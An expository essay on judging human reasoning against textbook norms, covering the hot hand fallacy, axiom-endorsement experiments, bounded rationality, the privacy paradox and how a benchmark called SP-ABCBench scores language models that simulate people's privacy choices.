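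The 1985 researchers did the same with shots when they calculated each player's percentages and then averaged them. Miller and Sanjurjo show that if a player always has a 50 percent chance of scoring and takes 100 shots, the hit rate after three hits will on average be 8 percentage points lower than the hit rate after three misses. Even a slightly higher hit rate after hits was therefore a sign of streaks. Among the 25 players who had runs of both three hits and three misses, the hit rate was on average 3 points higher after hits. Correcting for the bias raised this gap to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 players did better after hits. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points better than the median one.

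The size of the effect remains in dispute. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) avoided the bias by comparing each player's record with random reorderings of the same hits and misses. After they corrected for testing 26 players, only one player's record was consistently too streaky to be chance. The evidence in the 1985 data seemed to come from this player, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18.

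But the experiment was too small to rule out streaks in the others. Suppose one player in five has a 55 percent chance of scoring after a hit and a 45 percent chance after a miss, while the rest always have a 50 percent chance. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, an experiment would need about 15,500 shots to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and the 1985 experiment had 2,515. Fans may also still overestimate the strength of the hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano found no measurements of people's beliefs that they could compare directly with the shooting data.

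The fans' disagreement with the standard was a good reason to check it, but only a proof showed that it was wrong. A majority vote would not have revealed the error, because Miller and Sanjurjo found that nearly all the researchers and students they asked expected the coin to give one half.

Gigerenzer (2018) argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that researchers tend to see biases where there is only random error or no error at all. One reason he gives is that they overlook that small samples can behave differently from large ones, as in the coin example. He also suggests that some people have an interest in finding biases. After a jury awarded $5.3 billion in 1994 over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon funded studies of mock juries and used the results to argue on appeal that jurors could not do their job.

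Critics can also be too quick to excuse people. Kahneman joked in 1981 that some critics recognized only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Several researchers have therefore looked for evidence that could be used to distinguish a bad norm from a real mistake.

### Do better reasoners give the textbook answer?

In two studies, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who gave the textbook answer more often on one reasoning task also tended to do so on others, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Momentary lapses of attention alone would not produce this pattern. In one task, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically when the correct answer conflicted with how believable the conclusion was. For example, "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe.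 In another task, people chose between a large survey of car buyers and a friend's heartfelt story about one car.

Stanovich and West then compared the answers with students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Students with higher scores did better on both of these tasks and on the Linda problem. In their 2000 review, Stanovich and West treated such results as support for the textbook answers, because people who understand a problem better should be more likely to accept the right norm for it. But on base-rate problems like the cab problem, students who gave the Bayesian answer did not have higher SAT scores than the others. That fits Birnbaum's complaint that the cab problem leaves out facts the answer depends on.

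This is weak evidence for or against the standard. Students with high SAT scores may have taken more statistics courses or be better at guessing what a test-setter wants, and either would lead them to give the textbook answer even if it were wrong. They can also make the same mistake as everyone else, as people who knew a lot about probability did with the coin flips.

The lack of a correlation also does not show that a norm is wrong, because even able people can fail a badly presented problem. Gigerenzer reports that only 21 percent of 160 gynecologists could interpret a positive mammogram correctly before they learned to convert probabilities into numbers of women, compared with 87 percent afterward. In another study, a two-hour course raised college students' correct answers on Bayesian problems from 10 to 90 percent, and they did as well three months later. The standard answers to these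 problems were correct, and most people could reach them after training.

### Do people accept the rules on reflection?

Another approach is to explain the rule to people who break it and see whether they change their minds. The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous test case in 1953. In one version, a lottery has 100 tickets, and a person chooses between A and B, then between C and D. Prizes are in millions.

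| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A, which guarantees them a million, over B, but then choose D over C. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer either option in each pair. On the first 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. This follows from the independence axiom, the rule that mixing two options with the same chance of something else should not change which one a person prefers. Savage reversed one of his own choices after thinking it over, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

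Other people were harder to persuade. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a version of Allais's problem, showed them an argument for the choice they had not made, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern of choices still broke the axiom. If people understood the argument and rejected it, that is a serious problem for anyone who defends the axiom as a rule people would accept on reflection. But the arguments were about a particular problem, and Slovic and Tversky did not first ask people whether they wanted to follow the axiom in general.

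*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether people would keep a rule after seeing that their own choices broke it. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, saw rules as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

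Six of the rules were standard axioms. Among them, "irrelevant alternatives" means that someone who picks a lottery from three should also pick it when one of the others is removed. "Dominance" means choosing the lottery that is more likely to pay more than any given amount. "Transitivity" rules out circular preferences. "Branch independence" means that if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with the same new part in both should not change the choice between them. "Consistency" means making the same choice whenever the same options are offered.

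| Rule | People who selected it | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
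| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed their choices and dropped the rule, or changed their choices but still broke it.

To check whether people had selected the axioms just to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 11 percent selected these. When their choices conflicted with a reversed axiom, people dropped the axiom in 35 percent of cases and changed their choices in 20 percent, which is close to the opposite of what they did with the real axioms.

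The results are much weaker for independence, the axiom at stake in Allais's problem. In an online follow-up with 500 people, those who had selected independence and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 24 percent. For the reverse of independence, a rule designed to be unappealing, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. Because people revised their choices just as often to fit the unappealing rule, their revisions are poor evidence that independence is a good rule.

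The follow-up also does not support the idea that better reasoners are more likely to accept the textbook standard. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 versus 17 percent). Above-average scorers were about evenly split (27 versus 30 percent).

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

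The results for dominance support that explanation. It was the most popular rule, and it is hard to see why anyone who wants more money would knowingly break it, but people left nearly half of their violations in place. They also left more conflicts alone toward the end of the experiment than at the beginning (40 percent compared with 31), though this difference could be chance, and some of them may have been tired. People can therefore keep a choice without defending it, which also makes Slovic and Tversky's result less damaging to the independence axiom.

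A changed choice can be ambiguous too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the experiments in this field all involve some kind of "education" or "preaching", so people may be deferring to the teacher. People who select a rule for small lotteries also may not accept it everywhere. Sen's polite guest, for example, could follow the rule about irrelevant alternatives when choosing between lotteries and still leave the last apple.

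### Can facts about people settle what they ought to do?

In 2011 the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans rejected this way of defending norms. They argued that facts about what people do never imply anything about what people ought to do. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. Elqayam and Evans objected in particular to researchers who choose between two rival norms for a problem by picking the one that fits people's answers better. They wanted psychologists to describe how people think and stop evaluating it.

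The logical point is correct, but a fact can support a norm when combined with another norm. Suppose we accept that people should choose in ways they would endorse after careful thought. If someone who wants to follow transitivity sees that they have broken it and changes their choice, then their first choice was a mistake by their own standard. The data don't prove the premise, so it needs its own defense. Stanovich and West's test needs a different premise, that better reasoners are more likely to be right about the norm, and this premise is easier to doubt.

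Another common reply is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so human abilities limit what we can demand. This is a reason not to blame people for errors they couldn't avoid, but it doesn't change which answers are correct. For example, few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but the product is the same regardless.

How much human behavior matters therefore depends on the kind of norm. It does not affect whether a patient has cancer, though widespread disagreement with an answer key can be a reason to check the key. It matters more for rules about preferences, because these rules are meant to help people get what they want, and people have some authority over what that is. It matters most for social norms, since an act such as leaving the last apple is polite only because enough people think it is.

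A psychologist who only wants to explain behavior can give up grading it, but a hospital that has to decide whether to use an AI system's diagnoses must grade them.

### When thinking has a cost

Someone can also accept a norm and still have good reason to fall short of it. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality in the 1950s, argued that we should judge decisions in light of the limited time, information and computing power people have. A more recent version, called resource rationality, makes this precise. The best policy is the one with the highest value of

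expected value of the choices − cost of the thinking.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two phone plans, and the better one saves $20. The shopper can follow a quick rule, make a short comparison or read all the terms. The shopper's time is worth 50 cents a minute. The last column is for a machine that can do the same work for 1 cent a minute.

| Policy | Minutes | Chance of finding the better plan | Shopper, $20 at stake | Shopper, $200 at stake | Machine, $20 at stake |
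|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 0 | 80% | $16.00 | $160.00 | $16.00 |
| Short comparison | 2 | 90% | $17.00 | $179.00 | $17.98 |
| Full comparison | 10 | 95% | $14.00 | $185.00 | $18.90 |

With $20 at stake, the shopper should make the short comparison, even though it leads to the worse plan one time in ten. When that happens, the choice is still wrong and should be scored as wrong, but the shopper had no better way of choosing. Scoring single answers doesn't distinguish this shopper from a careless one.

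Gigerenzer defends visual illusions in a similar way. The eye gives the brain a flat image that could come from infinitely many scenes, and the brain has to guess which scene produced it. The guesses are usually right, and an illusion is a rare case in which a good method fails.

A researcher can excuse almost any behavior by deciding afterward how much the person's time was worth. If the shopper's time were worth more than $1 a minute, the quick rule would be best. Researchers therefore need to measure the value of time independently or make a prediction that could fail. Here, the theory predicts that the shopper will switch to the full comparison when the stakes rise to $200. If the shopper still uses the quick rule, the value of time was not the reason.

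### Do human limits excuse a machine?

A machine can sometimes avoid a mistake that would be reasonable for a person. The shopper's excuse doesn't apply to the machine in the last column, which should read all the terms even for $20 because its time costs so little.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, applies this idea to games of strategy. Teo splits a decision into the textbook answer and a human deviation from it, written δ:

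y(human) = y(textbook) + δ

y(language model) = y(textbook)

Teo argues that δ comes from people's limited ability to compute. In one game, for example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 will say 33. Someone who expects everyone else to say 33 will say 22, and repeating this step forever leads to 0, the textbook solution. People usually stop after one or two steps. A language model can give the solution without these steps, because its training text includes it. Teo therefore expects models to show almost no δ in well-known games. In new games, Teo expects them to make errors that depend on their computing budget and training rather than on human memory or attention.

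Teo has not yet tested this hypothesis, and it treats too much as a failure of computation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The textbook answer is to accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent. Teo counts this as part of δ. But someone who turns down $2 out of $10 knows that $2 is more than nothing. They are refusing to be treated unfairly, and more computing power would not change their mind. The numbers game has a similar problem, because a player who says 0 will probably lose against people who stop after two steps.

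In one of Teo's proposed tests, researchers reword a game. Teo predicts that human deviations will stay stable, while a model that imitates them will be sensitive to the wording. But people also respond to wording, as the two problems from 1979 show, so the test would have to use new wordings that don't turn gains into losses.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that people and language models have similar biases because both process information in sequence, with limited access to what comes later. According to its proof, removing the resulting bias exactly would take factorial time, which grows extremely fast (the factorial of 10 is about 3.6 million). If the proof applies to a given bias, we can't expect a model to be completely free of it. But a designer may still be able to reduce the bias with little computation, for example by presenting the same options in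 two orders and checking whether the answer changes.

Even when a model makes the same error as people, the cause may be different. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in language models, attributes these biases to statistical patterns in the training data rather than to the limits and evolutionary pressures that shaped human thinking. If so, a model could learn a shortcut from people who were short of time and keep using it even when it has enough time.

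One way to test whether a limit causes a mistake is to relax it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models more room to reason and measured how much an irrelevant detail changed their answers. It also recorded how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the models used to reason. When the researchers raised the limit from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose from 437 tokens to 620. That is far below the new limit, so lack of room is unlikely to explain any bias that remained at that limit. Lack of time is similarly unlikely to explain why a shopper ignores a $200 saving.

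Other excuses for human error do apply to models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test because of the prompt's format, just as a child may fail because of how a question is worded. Researchers often give human participants instructions and practice rounds but test models without either. It would be unfair to conclude from their scores that the model lacks an ability unless both had the same help.

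Whether an excuse is valid matters most to someone who wants to understand or improve a system. A developer who knows whether a mistake came from a confusing prompt or from the training data knows which one to fix. Whether the excuse is valid matters less to a pension fund member whose advice depends on how a brochure describes an investment, because they bear the cost either way.

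## Is the privacy paradox an error?

People who say they value their privacy and then give their data away may have a good excuse, as did the shopper who skipped the terms of two phone plans when little was at stake. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces the name "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. They asked people which of 17 pieces of personal information they would disclose, later asked for the information itself, and found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. The gap was no smaller when a less trustworthy kind of organization made the request.

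Other studies compare behavior with general attitudes instead of specific intentions. In a German experiment that Solove describes, people could buy a DVD from two online stores. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favorite color. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper store, although 95 percent said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In an American study of Gmail, respondents rated automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35 percent would pay for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year.

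Economists often trust what people's choices suggest they want (revealed preferences) over what people say they want (stated preferences). Some commentators therefore conclude that people care little about privacy and that governments should regulate it less. This argument works only if people's choices reveal a reasonably stable preference.

### How much is anonymity worth?

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. They offered 349 women a gift card for filling in a survey about spending. There were two kinds of card, an anonymous one worth $10 and a $12 one whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. Some shoppers were given one card and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two.

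| Starting point | Shoppers | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Held the $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Held neither, read about the $10 card first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Held neither, read about the $12 card first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Held the $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

Every shopper in the table could leave with $10 and anonymity or with $12 and a record of her purchases. Someone with wealth w therefore compares u(w + 10, anonymous) with u(w + 12, tracked), whichever card she starts with. Because the researchers assigned shoppers to the groups at random, standard theory predicts about the same percentage in every row. If the groups were alike, at least 42 percent of shoppers (52.1 minus 9.7) would have kept whichever card they received first. The order in which shoppers read about the cards had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

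The experiment has the same structure as the two problems from 1979. Effort is an unlikely explanation, because both bins of cards were within arm's reach. Confusion is also unlikely, since 95.7 percent of a separate group chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 tracked one.

The marketing professor Shane Frederick suggested a possible defense of the shoppers to Acquisti and colleagues. People who already have privacy may refuse to sell it to show that their dignity is not for sale, but declining to buy privacy doesn't send the same message. If shoppers cared about this, the two decisions were different for them, much as taking the last apple was different for Sen's polite guest. But it is hard to believe that so many people thought a $2 difference between gift cards involved their dignity.

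The researchers did not ask these shoppers how much they valued privacy, so the experiment can't show a gap between words and actions. It does show that a single choice is a poor measure of what privacy is worth to someone. An economist would conclude that about one in ten women would give up $2 for anonymity after watching only those holding the $12 card, but about half after watching only those holding the $10 card.

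### Why does more control lead to more disclosure?

Companies and regulators often respond to privacy concerns by giving people more control over their data. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012), in *Misplaced Confidences*, found that this can lead people to expose themselves more. They compare this effect to that of seat belts, which save fewer lives than engineers would expect because people who wear them tend to drive less carefully.

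In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for a new campus website. Half learned that the website would publish their profiles. The others learned that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control but also less exposure. Students answered 80.8 percent of the intrusive questions when publication was certain and 61.5 percent when it was random.

This looks inconsistent. If publishing an answer brings a benefit b and a risk r, a chance p of publication is worth p(b − r). Halving p halves this value but doesn't change its sign, so an answer worth giving when publication is certain is still worth giving when the chance is 50 percent.

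However, the researchers would read the answers whether or not they were published, and some students may have disliked that. Suppose a student gains 4 from publication, after subtracting its risks, and loses 3 by letting the researchers read the answer. Answering then gives the student 4 − 3 = 1 if publication is certain but 2 − 3 = −1 if it has a 50 percent chance, so in the uncertain case the student sensibly stays silent. Brandimarte and colleagues found no sign that students in the uncertain group had simply made less effort, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

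Their third experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers asked 134 people ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing and taking drugs. In one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups could answer without giving permission, which required ticking a box. With a single box for all the answers, people released about 25 percentage points more of their answers than the first group did. With a separate box for each question, they released about 36 points more.

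The boxes only added a private option. People who choose to publish when they could answer privately should also choose to publish when that option is missing. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule about irrelevant alternatives. Another group could also release their gender, age and country of birth, which makes people much easier to identify. Everyone in that group did, and they released about as many answers as the group with a single box and no such request.

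The boxes may have made the researchers seem more trustworthy, which would be a reason to disclose more. Brandimarte and colleagues say there is "no objective standard" for how much their participants should have revealed, so they look for error in people responding to things that shouldn't matter, such as a tick box, and ignoring things that should, such as the risk of being identified.

### Temptation or uncertainty?

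A common explanation for the paradox is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effects. A free app is useful today, while any harm from its data collection may be years off. People who know they have this bias should want to limit their own choices in advance, like a gambler who leaves their credit cards at home. But people who give up data because they can't tell what will happen to it should prefer to keep their options open until they know more.

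*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) used this difference to test the two explanations. The 357 participants could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a website publish their name and favorite drink. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. All the vouchers arrived at the same time. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 for some participants, and deciding immediately reduced it by $1 for others.

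| Condition | Kept privacy now | Disclosed now | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values now and later | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty is the main cause, because participants valued flexibility more than commitment. The evidence is weak. Fourteen percent paid a dollar to wait and 10 percent paid a dollar to commit to privacy, a difference that could easily be chance. Cofone relies more on the rise in waiting from 22 to 61 percent when deciding immediately cost a dollar. But waiting then earned people a dollar more, so those who cared about neither flexibility nor commitment would also have waited. When waiting was free, 78 percent decided without the extra information. And 29 percent agreed to immediate disclosure for $6 when they could have disclosed for $7 by answering an email a week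 later, which suggests that many just wanted to be finished.

People can also choose to remain uncertain. In an experiment by Svirsky (2025), participants chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one of the two options would mean giving out their Facebook profile. They could find out which one with a free click, but 56 percent didn't, and only 40 percent kept their profile private. Svirsky found that when people could see the trade-off, they were willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to protect the same profile. The effort of thinking can't excuse those who didn't click, because finding out took a single click. Some of them may have preferred not to know, so that they could take the money with a clear conscience.

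### Is disclosure a fair trade?

Other researchers believe that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks, a process they call the privacy calculus. On this account, someone can care about privacy and still disclose data when the benefit is large enough, just as someone who cares about money still spends it. If these researchers are right, people will disclose less when the risk is greater or easier to see.

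People sometimes do act on their privacy concerns. Solove cites a study of social media profiles in which the odds that a man listed his phone number were three times those for a woman, probably because women expected more unwanted contact. Acquisti and colleagues describe an experiment in which shoppers paid somewhat more to buy from stores with better privacy protection, but only when the privacy information was prominent.

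This account fits the DVD buyers less well. Cofone notes that when both stores charged the same price, buyers showed no preference for the one that asked for less sensitive data, so the saving can't have been their only reason. Solove attributes their behavior to a belief that giving a store their income and date of birth carried little risk, especially under the European Union's strict privacy laws.

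People can also trade away their data under a false belief about the terms. In one survey, 75 percent of people thought a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Someone who believes this may be acting sensibly when they hand over their data, but their choice doesn't show that they would accept the website's real terms.

### Do people have a real choice?

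Solove thinks that even a perfectly rational person could not manage their own privacy. They would have to read the policies of thousands of organizations and predict how each might combine their data with other data in the years to come. He therefore considers resignation a rational response. Resigned people disclose data because they expect to lose it anyway, which is different from being happy with the trade.

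People who are resigned to losing their privacy and people who don't mind disclosing may currently behave the same way. Solove cites a study in which people quickly abandoned privacy tools that took extra effort, and either group might do that. A better test would be to offer protection that works and takes no effort. Resigned people should accept it, while people who didn't mind disclosing would have little reason to.

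### Are the attitude and the choice about the same thing?

Solove's main argument is that there is no paradox. When people say they value privacy, they express a general attitude, which may include concern for other people's privacy. When they give a store their address, they judge that the risk is low in that situation. They would refuse to give it to a stalker. This argument is close to contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. By that standard, telling a store where to deliver a parcel doesn't sacrifice any privacy.

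If Solove is right, concern should predict behavior better when researchers ask about the specific behavior. Peng and colleagues report in a review that it does. In a 2023 analysis by Philipp Masur, the way researchers measured concern accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in results. Links between concern and behavior were stronger and more consistent when the questions closely matched the behavior.

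But matching the questions doesn't always close the gap. *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, 2023) cites research in which people's attitudes to app privacy did not predict which apps they downloaded. Solove's argument also works poorly for the 2007 study that gave the paradox its name, because that study compared intentions and behavior for the same pieces of information. People may be bad at predicting what they will do. In an experiment described on an LSE blog, participants overestimated how much real changes in data protection would affect their choices, and underestimated the effect of changes that only seemed to make them better or worse off.

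Privacy concern is somewhat related to behavior. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017), in *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, combined 166 studies covering 75,269 people in 34 countries. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but people who were more concerned used fewer online services, shared less information and took more steps to protect themselves. A later meta-analysis, published in 2020, concluded that the paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun, in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, dispute this conclusion, partly because the meta-analysis counted only the direct effect of concern on disclosure, when concern can also affect disclosure indirectly by changing what people intend to do.

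Even a strong correlation between privacy concern and behavior would not rule out a gap between how much people intend to disclose and how much they actually disclose. If everyone disclosed five more pieces of information than they intended to, the most concerned people could still disclose the least, and the correlation would remain.

### People who say they don't care

People can also dismiss privacy concerns and then object when their own information is exposed. In 2009 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court gave a speech that seemed to belittle worries about online privacy. A law professor then had students compile a dossier on Scalia from the internet, which included his home address and his wife's personal email address. Scalia called the exercise "perfectly legal, abominably poor judgment".

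Colnago and colleagues investigated how common such cases are. They asked 60 Americans what they did to protect their privacy, then asked 255 others about ten of the behaviors described. Most of this second group reported doing most of the things they were asked about. Three days later, 73 of them responded to general statements about privacy, and a majority dismissed privacy in some way despite having reported protective behavior.

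When the researchers asked people about these mismatches, some said they had acted for reasons unrelated to privacy. Someone may close an office door to keep out noise, for example, and the mismatch arises only because an observer calls this protecting privacy. Others said privacy concerned them only in certain situations. These explanations also apply to the opposite mismatch, in which people say they care about privacy and then disclose data. A person who says "I value my privacy" may mean something narrower than it sounds, as may a person who says "I have nothing to hide".

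### Worried chatbot users

Recent studies have found similar behavior among people who use chatbots. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The privacy paradox of LLMs*, showed that attackers could often extract email addresses and phone numbers from popular language models. They also interviewed 20 people and surveyed 204. Participants were strongly concerned about such leaks but kept using the models because they found them useful. Many expressed what the researchers call privacy cynicism.

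Continuing to use a chatbot may be reasonable even for someone with this worry. If a model learned a person's phone number from a web page during training, giving up chatbots wouldn't remove it, so the person would lose the benefit and still bear the risk. They can still limit their future exposure by being careful about what they type.

People report being selective about what they tell chatbots. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American chatbot users, who were moderately concerned about privacy and seldom read privacy policies. They were reluctant to share credit card and social security numbers but more willing to share preferences, such as a favorite snack. Frequent users tended to see more risk than others and were more likely to manage their privacy settings. These findings are self-reported, however, and the 2007 study is a reason to doubt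 that people disclose as little as they say.

### What should the answer key say?

Suppose a shopper says she values her privacy and then takes the $12 tracked card. Whether a benchmark should count her choice as an error depends on why she made it.

| Why she took the tracked card | Is it an error? | What a normative answer key could require |
|---|---|---|
| She already held it | Yes, if she would have kept the anonymous card had she started with that | The same choice from either starting point |
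| The extra $2 tempted her | Yes, if she had planned to stay anonymous and still endorses that plan | The choice she would commit to in advance |
| She thought $2 was worth more than anonymity | No, if she understood the terms | Her own informed choice |
| She expects companies to track her anyway | No, if she is right about that | The best of the options she really has |
| She values privacy but sees no risk in this case | No, if the risk is in fact low | A choice that fits the risk in this setting |

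The key's designer can mark a particular card as correct only if they know something about the shopper, such as her plans or what she buys. Without that, the designer can still test for consistency by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking that the choice stays the same. The gift-card experiment is good evidence that many people would fail such a test. But the test compares only choices with each other, so a person could pass by taking the tracked card every time while sincerely saying that privacy matters to them.

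An answer key based on typical human behavior needs to specify the situation, but it doesn't need to settle why people disclose their data. Either 52 percent or 10 percent of shoppers preferred anonymity to an extra $2, depending on which card they already held. Without this detail, a benchmark has no single human answer to compare a model with.

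## How are models scored on privacy decisions?

A benchmark can test whether a model behaves like the gift-card shoppers, who tended to keep whichever card they already held. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such benchmark, SP-ABCBench, with 30 tests drawn from 15 studies of how people think and behave when their privacy or security is at stake. Some other benchmarks test whether a model can predict particular people's answers. Others count how often a model breaks a privacy norm, without comparing it with human behavior.

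### Comparing simulated groups with real ones

For each test, Li and colleagues prompt a language model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, education and income. They repeat this with different details until they have as many simulated people as the original study had participants. Then they compare the two groups and calculate a score from 0 to 100, using a different formula for each type of test.

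Four tests use questionnaires about attitudes. Their score depends on d, which is the gap between the simulated and human averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary:

score = 100 × (1 − |d| / 2).

If real people average 5.5 on a seven-point scale and simulated people average 5.8, d is about 0.25 and the score is 87.5. A gap of two standard deviations or more scores 0. Because d compares averages, a simulated group can score well even if its members all give nearly the same answer.

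Fifteen tests look at relationships between measures, such as whether people with stronger views on security also intend to behave more safely. Li and colleagues call these coherence tests, although they check for the relationships found in people, not for logical consistency. If the published figure is x* and the simulated one is x, then

score = 100 × (1 − |x − x*| / τ).

The tolerance τ is 0.5 for correlations and 2 for t-statistics, which measure differences between groups such as men and women. If the published correlation is 0.45 and the simulated one is 0.30, the score is 70.

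The remaining 11 tests cover behavior. Most compare how often simulated people do something in two situations. Let r be the rate in the situation where the original study found more of the behavior, divided by the rate in the other situation. Then

score = 50r, if r is 1 or less,

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100,

and any higher ratio scores 100.

The attitude and relationship formulas compare the model with a human value, but the behavior formula uses only the direction of the human effect, not its size. The table applies the behavior formula to the gift cards, where r is the share of people who keep the anonymous card divided by the share who give up the tracked card for it. The last column uses the *SimBench* formula, which compares the shares directly with those of the real shoppers.

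| Group | Keep the anonymous card | Switch to the anonymous card | r | SP-ABCBench score | *SimBench* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 40 | −24 |
| No effect | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Small effect | 42% | 30% | 1.4 | 54 | 28 |
| The real shoppers | 52.1% | 9.7% | 5.4 | 68 | 100 |
| Extreme effect | 100% | 1% | 100 | 100 | −33 |

The real shoppers would score only 68. A model could score 100 by making nearly everyone keep the card they started with, even though its percentages would be further from the human ones than an even split would be. A model can therefore raise its behavior score by exaggerating a human effect. The benchmark's appendix says that results closer to the published ones are better on five of the behavior tests, but the formula doesn't give higher scores for being closer.

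In the benchmark's best results, Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behavior tests. By their formula, a score that high requires a ratio of at least 63. If 1 percent of a simulated group does something in one situation, at least 63 percent must do it in the other. People are unlikely to respond that strongly to a change in how a web page looks.

One of the tests asks simulated people to sign up for a website, with or without a visible link to a privacy policy. Under one type of prompt, all 100 gave false or partial information when there was no link, but only 21 did when there was one. Li and colleagues consider this close to the published effect. In a real group of 100, though, at least one person would very likely give their real details without the link.

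### What does an average of 60 mean?

Li and colleagues tested twelve models released in 2025. Given only demographic details, the models averaged between 50.4 (GPT-4.1) and 63.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) over all 30 tests. A model that ignores the situation completely gets 50 on a behavior test, and the median behavior score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. In a typical behavior test, then, the change that had affected real people made little difference to the simulated people.

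On relationship tests, a model that shows no correlation scores 60 if the published correlation is 0.2, but only 10 if it is 0.45. An overall average therefore combines scores that mean different things. Li and colleagues say that a score of around 60 usually means the model gets the direction of an effect right but not its size, or that its simulated people are too alike. They advise against using such simulations to estimate how many people will adopt a product or how large an effect will be.

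Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-4.1 Mini beat GPT-4.1 by more than 10 points, and letting GPT-5 reason more lowered its average from 60.0 to 59.1. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too consistent and idealized to imitate people who make hurried decisions about privacy. But the rankings depend heavily on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first when the prompt included demographic details, but ninth when it also gave each simulated person a name and a life story. Changing the tolerances in the attitude and relationship formulas barely affected the rankings, but the researchers did not include the behavior formula in this check.

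### Which prompts raised the scores?

Besides demographic details and life stories, Li and colleagues tried describing the person's general approach to privacy and security, or traits relevant to the particular test. The test-specific descriptions gave the best average on behavior (58.6) but the worst on attitudes (54.5). Descriptions of a general approach did much better on attitudes (71.9).

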